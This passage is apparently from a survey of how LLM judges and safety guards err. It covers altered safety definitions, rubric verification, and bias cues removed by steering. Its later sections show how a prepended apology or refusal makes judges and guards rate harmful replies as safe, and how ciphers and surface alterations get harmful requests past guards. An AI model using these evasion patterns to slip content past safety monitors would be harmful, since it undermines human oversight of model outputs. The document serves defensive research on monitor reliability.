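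In the other test, the researchers kept the altered safety definitions but asked the judges to sort requests into classes 1 and 2, without mentioning safety. The judges then made more than twice as many changes, though still fewer than the definitions required. Both versions used the same requests and rules, so an inability to understand them can't explain the difference.

That leaves two explanations. The judge may work out the policy's answer but still output "unsafe" because of a trained association, which would be an error at r. Or the mention of safety may lead it to apply its trained standard from the start, so that the policy's answer never forms, which would be an error at g. Alloula and colleagues recorded only outputs, which can't distinguish between the two.

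Their study also shows a clear failure at h, where no probe could have recovered a word's meaning because the judge had never learned it. On 194 English requests that used slang or referred to events after July 2024, explaining the unfamiliar terms in the prompt raised the judges' F1 score by an average of 0.06.

### Errors on single rubric items

Rubrics replace one broad definition with many narrow questions, which should make verdicts depend less on a judge's own standard. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 items. For each item, the model judged whether a research report or a coding agent's record met one requirement. The reports averaged 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400.

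The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on requirements that the work met and on those it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding records, at 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as the annotators.

Peng and colleagues read the strongest models' errors and found two main kinds. The judge either accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement or added a requirement that the rubric didn't contain, such as particular wording. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked a missing step. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more permissive, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict.

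Their illustration of the task shows a different mistake, in which the judge answers a related question instead of the one in the rubric. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant declines, citing a hidden rule it was told not to mention. The question in the rubric is whether the assistant avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The judge marks this criterion as met because the assistant protected the key.

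Some of these errors depend on how strict the judge is overall. When the prompt required explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records rose by 11.8 points, while Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. Others depend on how many items the judge marks at once. Every model tested did worse on coding records when it marked four or five items in one call, often by more than ten points. The same judge would have marked many of those items correctly if asked about each one separately, but that doesn't mean the right marks were in its activations during the combined call, because it may never have looked up the evidence for them.

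### Scores and the probabilities behind them

Many rubrics ask for a score from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and a single number discards much of what the judge computed. Suppose a judge gives the scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.30 for one reply, and 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.05 for another. It outputs 4 for both, but the probability-weighted average is 3.95 for the first reply and 3.15 for the second.

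*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares this weighted score with two alternatives. If p(i) is the probability of score i on a scale from 1 to n, and z is the residual stream where the score is due, the three are

S_p = Σ i · p(i), summed over i = 1 to n

S_b = p("yes"), after asking whether the reply is good

S_probe = g(z), where g is a probe trained on labelled replies

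The researchers call all three scores latent, but only the probe reads activations.

Plain scores were inconsistent and often tied. When judges sampled ten scores for the same reply, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the reply that GPT-4 judged better a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and an equal or higher score in 92.6%.

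Both probability scores matched or beat the plain scores at ranking pairs, with gains of up to five percentage points in average accuracy. S_p was also among the best methods at matching ratings of single replies, with correlations near 0.6 for the strongest judges. The probes were most useful where the output probabilities were poor, as with Qwen3 14B's weighted scores. The clearest example is Prometheus, a model fine-tuned to rate replies. It didn't follow the prompts for S_p and S_b, so those scores failed completely. A probe on its activations still worked, which means the failure was at r.

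### Combining the layers

Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, combined the output probabilities with readings from earlier layers. Like the lens probe for pairs of replies, their method applies the judge's final matrix W to the residual stream h_ℓ at every layer, which gives each possible score s a logit at each layer. It then averages the logits with weights w_ℓ, converts them to probabilities and takes the weighted score:

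z(s) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ (h_ℓ W)_s

P(s) = e^z(s) / Σ_s′ e^z(s′)

score = Σ_s s · P(s)

The method needs no labels if the weights are equal. The weights can also come from a small labelled set, which the researchers used once per judge rather than once per benchmark. The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over three general-quality benchmarks and over judging with and without written reasoning.

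| Judge | Stated score | Probability-weighted | All layers, equal weights | All layers, fitted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

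The second column of scores uses only the judge's output, so the gain from internal information is the difference between that column and the ones to its right. This gain is tiny for Mistral Small, but for Llama 3.1 8B it is 0.053 with equal weights, slightly more than the gain from the probabilities. Equal weights use no labels, so the 0.053 gain can't come from the annotators' preferences.

Averaging the layers may help partly because it makes the judge's probabilities less extreme. Softening the final layer's probabilities without averaging would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

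Written reasoning before scoring recovers much of the information that the earlier layers add. When Llama 3.1 8B scored immediately, the correlation averaged 0.327 for the stated score, 0.401 for the weighted score and 0.489 for all layers with equal weights. When it reasoned first, the figures were 0.446, 0.458 and 0.474, so the earlier layers added only 0.016 to the weighted score's correlation.

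### Two benchmarks where nothing was recovered

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no such gain on two Indian-language benchmarks in which people had scored individual answers against a rubric. They used 80 answers from each benchmark. The table gives the average rank correlation with the human scores.

| Benchmark | Judges | Stated score | Best single layer | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samiksha | 50 | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
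| Pariksha | 44 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

They had predicted this. They argue that probes help with pairs of answers because length and position distort the verdict, and a judge that scores one answer at a time has no second answer to compare on length or position. To explain why Lai and colleagues did find gains with single answers, they propose more generally that reading a judge's internals helps when the error arises at its output stage. Such errors include a bias towards longer answers and badly calibrated score probabilities.

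The null result weakly supports this rule. The judges' stated scores had almost no correlation with the human scores, which suggests that the judges applied the rubric badly, that the output stage introduced errors, or both. Nothing the researchers extracted from the activations tracked the human scores either, as one would expect if the judges misread the answers or the rubric. Samiksha is in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and many of the judges are small models that may read these languages poorly. However, the probe had fewer than 80 training examples, which might also explain its near-zero correlations.

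The judges may also have applied a different standard from the annotators. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 judges on two Indian-language benchmarks. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% as high as agreement among people. Most of that gap closed on the one rubric with a checkable answer. If so, the activations of such judges could clearly encode a score, but it would follow the judges' standard rather than the annotators'.

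### Finding the output error first

The proposed rule risks being circular, because a researcher may decide that the output stage was at fault only after a probe has succeeded. The results from Lai and colleagues allow a partial test, since a judge's output probabilities can be checked without reading its layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, weighting the scores by those probabilities reduced agreement with people, which suggests the probabilities were poor. Using the earlier layers then added 0.074 to agreement. In Mistral Small, where the probabilities helped, the layers added 0.007. InternLM3 fits this pattern less well, because its probabilities also helped, but equal weights did worse than those probabilities and fitted weights did better.

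Developers also use language models to grade whether a passage answers a search query. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2026) compared such grades with probes on six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. One of its datasets covers seven languages and has equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant passages. Aya-Expanse-8B labeled 95.4% of them relevant and Llama 3.1 8B labeled 85.6% relevant, while Qwen2.5-7B labeled 42.5% relevant, closer to the true 50%. Because only half the passages are relevant, Aya-Expanse-8B's grades can be right at most about 55% of the time, however well the model distinguishes the passages internally.

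Researchers can see this kind of output error before training a probe. If the rule holds, probes should improve on the stated grades most in Aya-Expanse and least in Qwen2.5. Bernardelle and colleagues found that probes matched or beat the stated grades in several of the six models, which is compatible with the rule. They put all passages for a query in either the training data or the test data, so the probes couldn't score well by remembering queries. But moving the threshold might correct an excess of "relevant" grades just as well, so this comparison doesn't show that the activations held more information than the stated grades.

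*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar contrast in small models, whose hidden states contained useful information about quality even though their written judgments were weak.

### One evaluation behind several answer formats

All of this assumes that a judge has a separate output stage. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a stage in five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The models judged grammar, logical entailment, sentence similarity, reply quality and review sentiment. For each task, they gave a rating from 1 to 5 under one prompt and a label such as "Yes" or "No" under another.

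The researchers used pairs of prompts that call for different ratings and estimated how much each connection between two components contributes to the difference. For a connection from component S to component R, the estimate is

importance = ∇R · (S₁ − S₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the sender's activations on the two prompts, and ∇R measures how strongly the expected rating responds to a small change at the receiver. Keeping only the most important connections gives a circuit. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in the rating.

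Feldhus and colleagues then traced one circuit for ratings and one for labels. They call the components that both circuits share the "latent evaluator" and the rest "task formatters". In Gemma 3 12B's grammar judgments, three of 17 attention heads belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit. The shared components were mostly in the middle and later layers.

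Switching off the shared part destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it lowered scores on general knowledge tests no more than switching off an equal number of random components did, though the drop could still be large. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, while random removals lowered it to 20%. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, whose score fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removals, so its shared part is evidently used for more than judging.

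These experiments support the idea of an error at r with evidence from inside the model, since two formats can start from the same evaluation and end in different answers. They don't show that the shared evaluation is right. In one example, Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, and answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Both answers understate the similarity, so some of the error probably arises before the formats separate. The interventions by Mukherjee and Sitaram also suggest that less may happen after the evaluation than this account implies. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed only in the last tenth of the layers, much later than when they compared two answers.

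None of the five tasks involved a safety policy, but the same reasoning applies to the altered definitions that Alloula and colleagues tested. Training may have biased how a judge produces the labels "safe" and "unsafe" but not "1" and "2". A researcher could test this with the method that Jang and colleagues used for negated questions. The researcher would train a probe on a judge's answers in the version with classes 1 and 2, then apply it to activations from the safety version, using only requests where the two answers differ. If the probe still predicted the answer from the version with classes 1 and 2, the judge would have worked out what the policy required but reported something else.

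Human labels under the new definition would be unsuitable for training that probe, because it could learn the new rule from the labels alone. It would probably score close to 100% on the sports definition even if the judge had not been given the policy.

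## Apologies, disclaimers and other changes of presentation

A judge should change some of its verdicts under a looser policy, but none when only the tone of a reply changes. Yet many judges rate harmful content as safer when an apology comes before it.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 general-purpose judges from 2023 and 2024 on 2,303 pairs of replies to requests about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. They altered the replies in ways that shouldn't affect safety, by putting an apologetic refusal in front of an otherwise unchanged reply, adding an invented source, closing with an offer of further help, or having a model rephrase the reply at greater length.

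In one test, the judge compared a reply with an altered copy of that reply, so the right answer was a tie. The second column of the table gives the share of these comparisons that the apologetic copy won, minus the share it lost. In the other test, the judge compared replies from two different models. The researchers altered every reply from one model and recorded how many percentage points that model's share of wins rose or fell.

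| Judge | Apology, against its own copy | Apology, against another model | Invented source, against another model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −7 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −5 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −5 |
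| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −5 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −8 |

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time. That test exaggerates the problem, though, because the apology was the only difference between the two replies. The second test is closer to how developers compare models. In that test, an apology shifted the results by at most 15 points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two models that are about equally safe. Greater length and offers of help shifted the results by about two points at most.

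Larger judges weren't consistently more robust. In the second test, the apology affected the smaller judge more in four of the five families, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were the most sensitive judges. Larger judges agreed with human annotators more often. Overall agreement ranged from 62% to 71%, but it was a poor guide to robustness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe replies in a labelled dataset contain an apology, a judge that reacts only to apologies will still agree with the annotators.

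The researchers also tried juries, in which several judges vote. The best one combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two had opposite position biases. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected it. Command R Plus alone was almost unaffected by apologies. They chose the jury's members using results from the same test, so the jury might do worse on new data.

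More recent judges may do better. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that most of the judges it tested were robust to most changes of tone, counting only verdict changes beyond those seen on identical reruns. It also separates additions that only affect tone, such as a disclaimer, from additions that make a claim. A refusal placed before harmful content makes a false claim, since the reply goes on to comply. A judge misled by an apology may therefore be accepting the reply's description of itself rather than rewarding politeness.

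### Agreement with people

Judges also disagree with people about unaltered replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three annotators on 596 replies from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for this task, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short prompt. The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's other figures.

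| Judge | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Share of replies called harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.835 | 0.901 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.810 | 0.772 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.940 | 0.621 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.889 | 0.571 | 3% |

Researchers who try to get harmful output from a model report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. With these judges, the same replies would give a rate of 53% or 3%.

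The comparison favours the classifier, because its developers built this dataset to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the prompt for the other three judges. Their high precision and low recall suggest that they strongly favour "No", which a different threshold might partly correct. Gao reports only verdicts at a fixed threshold, so it's unclear how well the judges' probabilities ranked the replies.

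People can also deliberately cause judges to make errors. In Gao's tests, attacks reversed more than half of the correct "harmful" verdicts they targeted for each of the four judges.

Some disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight evaluators, including classifiers, prompted judges and a simple search for refusal phrases, on 1,040 replies from two Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled the replies. The evaluators' agreement with these labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them harmless, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled harmful.

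In one case, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. Without a definition of harm, neither verdict is plainly wrong. By contrast, OpenAI's moderation tool was clearly wrong to flag refusals that mentioned bombs. It was given only the reply, not the request.

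Such differences can change a study's conclusion. The two models produced harmful replies about equally often according to the human labels (4.2% and 5.0%). The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to the moderation tool, so which model looked safer depended on the evaluator.

### When the replies come from elsewhere

A judge that agrees with people on one set of replies may not do so on another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies that differed from the usual validation data. The replies came from other models, responded to several kinds of adversarial prompt, and covered subjects that vary in how hard they are to judge. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four specialised judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier,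 which was 90% accurate in Gao's study, scored between 45% and 58% on replies to plain harmful requests, depending on the model that wrote them.

A badly placed threshold doesn't explain this. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge, JailJudge, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the type of adversarial prompt. Averaging several judges didn't help much, because the judges often made the same mistakes. On some requests, they agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

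However, Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and people considered just 22% of them harmful. This selection removes most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and leaves many harmless replies that the first judge had wrongly flagged. The results therefore show that a second judge is poor at correcting the first one's false alarms, not that judges are close to chance in ordinary use.

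Subject matter also affects judges in less adversarial settings. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges on replies to adversarial requests in Chinese and found that none had both the highest recall and the lowest false-alarm rate.

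These studies examined only the judges' outputs. The replies that Schwinn and colleagues collected would be a good test for probes, because the judges' scores ranked them so badly that a probe could do well only by detecting information the scores lack.

### Bias directions

The best evidence on how presentation affects a judge internally comes from scoring answer quality, not safety. General-purpose judges have similar weaknesses when scoring quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 types of bias and found that even strong judges remain susceptible to several.

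Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. They then added cues to the answers, such as the name of a weaker model as the supposed author, or a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. On average across cue types, unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points, while favourable cues raised them by at most 0.24. The note about reviewers had the largest effect, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points. Xu and colleagues count any change as bias because the answer itself is the same, though other people's opinions are arguably evidence about quality.

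To find what the cues change internally, they recorded the residual stream at the last token before the score, with and without the cue. They used only pairs where the score had moved by at least two points in the expected direction. For each pair, the change in the activations at layer ℓ is

Δh_ℓ = h_ℓ(answer with cue) − h_ℓ(original answer)

One way to get a bias direction is to take a typical value of these differences, such as their median, and scale it to length one. Another is to train a linear classifier to separate ordinary activations from strongly displaced ones and use its weights as the direction. The two methods gave similar but not identical directions. The directions differed between types of cue, and about three to five dimensions captured most of the change for each type.

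Xu and colleagues then used these directions to steer three open judges at a single layer. Adding a cue's direction to the activations for an unaltered answer changed the score much as the cue itself did. Random directions of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different type of cue had less effect than the matching one but more than a random one, so the types seem to partly share a mechanism. The experiments therefore show that the directions causally influence the score, but Xu and colleagues don't claim that a cue affects the score only through its direction.

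Subtracting the direction from the activations for a biased answer moved its score back towards the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, this removed 52% to 62% of the difference between the distributions of biased and original scores, depending on the cue. Rewriting the text to weaken the cue removed only 9% to 15%, but this was a weak baseline because, when the cue is just an added note, deleting the note would restore the original input and score.

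### Predicting an error and correcting it

The directions can also predict which scores a cue will lower. Xu and colleagues measured how far each answer's activations lie along the bias directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and used logistic regression to predict whether the score would fall by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used for training, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.82. A more complex classifier with more features did better on familiar benchmarks but reached only 0.75 on the new ones.

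GPT-4o mini, which read only the text, had an AUROC of 0.62 on the new benchmarks, but it had no training examples, while the activation-based predictor had many. The new benchmarks also contained the same types of cue as the training data. Cues differ greatly in how much they lower scores, so recognising the type would help with the prediction, and the activations indicated almost perfectly whether a cue was present (AUROC 0.97). A text classifier trained on the same examples might do nearly as well.

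Even a good predictor of this kind doesn't supply the right verdict. Suppose a safety judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong, and a predictor flags 150 as unreliable, of which 60 are wrong. A person who reviews the flagged verdicts can correct those 60 errors. If the developer instead reverses all 150, 60 become right but 90 become wrong, so total errors rise from 100 to 130. Reversing all the flagged verdicts reduces errors only when more than half of them are wrong. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 10, the developer would also have to know how far to raise each score.

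Steering comes closer to a correction, but Xu and colleagues applied it to answers they already knew had lost points because of a cue. They also aimed to restore the judge's own earlier score, which may have been wrong. A judge that overrates an answer with no added cues would still overrate it after steering.

### Guards that take refusal for safety

There is evidence of actual correction in safety guards, for the same kind of apology that misled general-purpose judges. The cause here seems to be the training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train guards. All 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuardMix are labeled "harmless", as are 99.4% of those in GR-Train. Developers often get their harmless examples from models that refuse and their harmful ones from models that don't, so a guard can do well in training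 by detecting signs of refusal.

Feng and colleagues tested guards by adding a refusal sentence to harmful replies and leaving the rest unchanged. WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, changed its verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the 282 harmful replies in one test set. It had originally caught 67% of them, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. Adding unrelated control sentences reversed only 0.7% of verdicts. More complete refusals had a larger effect than fragments.

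Two guards were trained on data with more varied safe replies, including warnings and offers of alternatives. Refusals affected them barely more than control sentences did. This supports the training-data explanation, although these guards may differ from the rest in other ways.

Feng and colleagues then searched seven guards for the components responsible. They learned an on-off switch for each attention head and each MLP neuron, using 300 cases where a refusal had misled the guard and 150 ordinary replies. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's correct outputs, and those switched off had to reproduce its mistakes when run instead. Switching off the second group, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, gave these results on the same test set. The precision figures are calculated from the study's F1 scores and recall.

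| Guard | Harmful replies with reversed verdicts | Recall without added refusals | Precision without added refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% → 2.9% | 67% → 72% | 87% → 81% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% → 11.7% | 74% → 77% | 83% → 76% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% → 8.5% | 76% → 78% | 84% → 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% → 0.4% | 64% → 77% | 70% → 56% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% → 0.4% | 62% → 77% | 83% → 71% |
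| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% → 0.4% | 77% → 73% | 76% → 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% → 0.0% | 81% → 82% | 77% → 76% |

Reversals fell by 79% on average, and the guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before. The change also worked on other datasets and when the refusal appeared elsewhere in the reply.

Part of the improvement may come from a shifted threshold. Both versions of Llama Guard became more likely to label any reply harmful, which raised recall and lowered precision. Lowering the original guard's threshold until its recall matched would show how much the switched-off components matter. Qwen3Guard 8B is better evidence because its reversals disappeared while its recall and precision barely changed.

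This goes further than predicting an error, because the modified guard itself outputs the right verdict. The original guard could also do this once the refusal was removed from the reply, but it may not have recognised the harm while the refusal was there. The components that Feng and colleagues switched off may have stopped the guard from recognising the harm, or they may have overridden that assessment later. A probe trained on unaltered replies and applied to the original guard's activations for the altered ones could help distinguish these cases.

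Five of the guards also label whether a reply refuses or complies, and this label often stayed the same when the verdict on harm reversed. In Qwen3Guard 8B, the label changed from "compliance" to "refusal" in only 19% of the reversals. Developers could therefore have people review any reply that a guard labels as harmless but also as complying with a harmful request. This would raise some false alarms, but it wouldn't require access to the guard's activations.

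## Disguised text: whether the guard read what it let through

An added refusal leaves the harmful part of a reply in plain English, which a guard can read. People also try to get harmful requests past guards by disguising the text in ways the protected model may still understand. A guard that passes a disguised request may have been unable to read it, or may have read it and answered "safe" anyway.

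In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) read guards' activations to try to separate these two failures, which an attack success rate can't distinguish. They call it a capability failure if the guard never represented the harmful content, and a policy failure if it did but still answered "safe". More training on verdicts can correct a policy failure by giving the guard a better rule for turning what it represents into a verdict. For a capability failure, the developer has to restore the text before the guard sees it or teach the guard to read it, because a better rule can't use content that isn't in the activations.

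### Crossing the probe with the verdict

The study covers Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard 7B. It used 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic. Each guard was given every request in plain text and under 19 alterations, including ciphers, reordering and changes to the surface of the text. A short sentence before each altered request named the alteration.

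Zhang and colleagues trained the probe, a logistic regression, on a guard's activations for the plain requests, then applied it unchanged to the activations for the altered ones. A probe trained on the altered requests could have learned any difference between the harmful and harmless sets, even if the guard had not recovered the requests' meaning. The researchers tried all 32 layers at both the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt, and kept the best of these 64 combinations for each alteration.

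The verdict comes from the same run of the guard, which blocks a request if "unsafe" has a higher logit than "safe". In an early version of this measurement, the researchers read the wrong token in one guard, which made it appear to block nothing when it blocks almost everything. They now check that the two verdict words together have nearly all the probability at the token they read.

They count a request as represented if its probe score is higher than 75% of the scores for harmless requests under the same alteration. Combining this with the verdict gives four outcomes, plus one for alterations where the probe fails its controls:

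| Probe result | Guard answers "unsafe" | Guard answers "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content represented | Blocked on content | Policy failure |
| Content not represented | Blocked without reading | Capability failure |
| Probe fails its controls | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

The last row is for cases where the probe doesn't work under an alteration, because its low scores are then no evidence that the guard couldn't read the text. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that a linear classifier can't find the property at the place it reads. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a companion study with the same first author, report that their software first recorded such cases as "not decoded", which created a whole band of false results.

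### What each control removed

The next table shows how many of the 19 alterations passed as the researchers added controls. The "unreadable" columns count those that the general-purpose model underlying the guard could not undo for any request. The researchers used these underlying models because guards output only verdicts and can't write out the original text.

| Controls | Llama Guard 3 | Of these, unreadable | WildGuard | Of these, unreadable |
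| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | at least 10 | 12 | at least 7 |
| Length-matched test | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Control floor added | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Item holdout added | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The significance test shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the altered requests 200 times and records the best AUROC of the 64 combinations each time. An alteration passes if its AUROC with the real labels beats at least 95% of the shuffled results. Like the shuffled-label test in the study of paired replies, this test can't rule out that surface features explain the result.

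Length is one such feature. The harmful requests average 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, so length alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.654. The alterations preserve this difference. The length-matched test shuffles labels only among requests of similar length, so the shuffled results keep whatever advantage length provides, and the probe has to do better than them. Mukherjee and Sitaram dealt with the same problem by removing surface features from the probe's input.

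The control floor adapts an idea from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), in which Hewitt and Liang tested how much of a probe's accuracy came from memorisation. They assigned each word a random label, which a probe could predict only by memorising it. When identifying parts of speech, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate and a small neural network 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%, so the network's accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about the activations than the linear probe's.

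Zhang and colleagues used the unreadable alterations as their control, since a guard should have no content to represent there. They set the floor at

floor = mean AUROC on unreadable alterations + 2 × standard deviation

Any other alteration had to score above this floor, which ruled out what had been the study's largest result. Under one cipher, Llama Guard blocked none of the 100 harmful requests but seemed to represent 77 of them. The cipher had also passed the length-matched test, because no shuffle produced as high an AUROC. But the model underlying Llama Guard couldn't undo this cipher at all. Unless the guard had learned to, the probe must have detected surface features of the altered text. In WildGuard, three alterations gave similar false results, of 66 to 76 requests per 100.

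Such errors are largest where a guard blocks least. The rate of policy failures is roughly the share of harmful requests that the probe counts as represented, multiplied by the share that the guard passes. If the guard passes everything, every false reading by the probe becomes a policy failure. Even a probe with no information would then report about 25 policy failures per 100 harmful requests, because the threshold is set so that a quarter of harmless requests score above it. So when a guard blocks nothing, a high rate of "represented" requests could be a real finding or the result of a broken probe.

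The floor excludes every unreadable alteration, but this result is partly circular because those alterations define the floor. The item holdout is more independent and addresses a subtler problem.

The probe was tested on new alterations of the same requests it was trained on. If a guard can read a disguised request, its activations resemble those for the plain version, so the probe can output the label it learned for that request without detecting any harm. To prevent this, the researchers trained the probe on half of the requests and tested it on altered versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. The original figure was already suspicious because a probe trained on some plain requests and tested on others reached only 0.935 at the same place in the guard.

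Halving the training data could also have lowered the score. To check this, the researchers tested each new probe on altered versions of its own training requests. Under the readable surface alterations, AUROC was 0.147 to 0.238 higher on these requests than on new ones. Under the unreadable alterations, the difference was at most 0.048. The floor couldn't reveal the problem because the researchers had calculated it from alterations that also hide which request is which, so the probe had almost nothing to recognise.

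The holdout removed one more alteration from Llama Guard's list because its AUROC, 0.706, was just below the floor of 0.707. That margin means little, since the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across the splits. But in the holdout the probe did worse on this alteration than on the cipher that had produced the false result, which is a good reason to discard the alteration.

### Controls on the verdict

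A guard can also block a disguised request only because the prompt names the alteration or the text looks strange. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports a similar problem in chat models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones in plain text. Under one alteration it refused 99% of both, which would look like excellent safety in a test with only harmful requests.

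Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the guards harmless plain requests with the same naming sentence in front. WildGuard blocked 44 of 100, compared with 45 without the sentence. Under one alteration, it blocked only 25 of 100 harmful requests, and the probe had suggested 56 policy failures. Because WildGuard blocked these harmful requests less often than harmless plain ones, the researchers didn't interpret its verdicts there as responses to content, and they dropped the alteration. The alteration had also cleared the floor by only 0.004. That left three alterations for each guard.

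The guards showed little sign of blocking text merely for looking disguised. Among the six remaining combinations of guard and alteration, at most 1 request per 100 was blocked without the probe counting it as represented. But this figure comes from a looser threshold and a probe trained on all the requests. At the usual threshold, the figure was at most 4 per 100 and rose to between 7 and 26 when the requests were held out of the probe's training, so it is still unclear whether the guards block text for looking disguised.

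### What survives

One of the three remaining alterations leaves the words intact, so the researchers treat it as a control. The table gives the results for the other two, which are both surface changes and are labelled A and B here. Figures are per 100 harmful requests. The ranges cover the middle 95% of the random splits, and the last column is a quarter of the number passed.

| Guard and alteration | Passed | Policy failures, no item holdout | Policy failures, item holdout | Expected from an uninformative probe |
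| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, A | 17 | 17 | 8.1 (2–16) | 4.3 |
| WildGuard, A | 29 | 23 | 6.8 (2–14) | 7.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, B | 8 | 7 | 3.3 (0–8) | 2.0 |
| WildGuard, B | 25 | 23 | 4.1 (0–10) | 6.3 |

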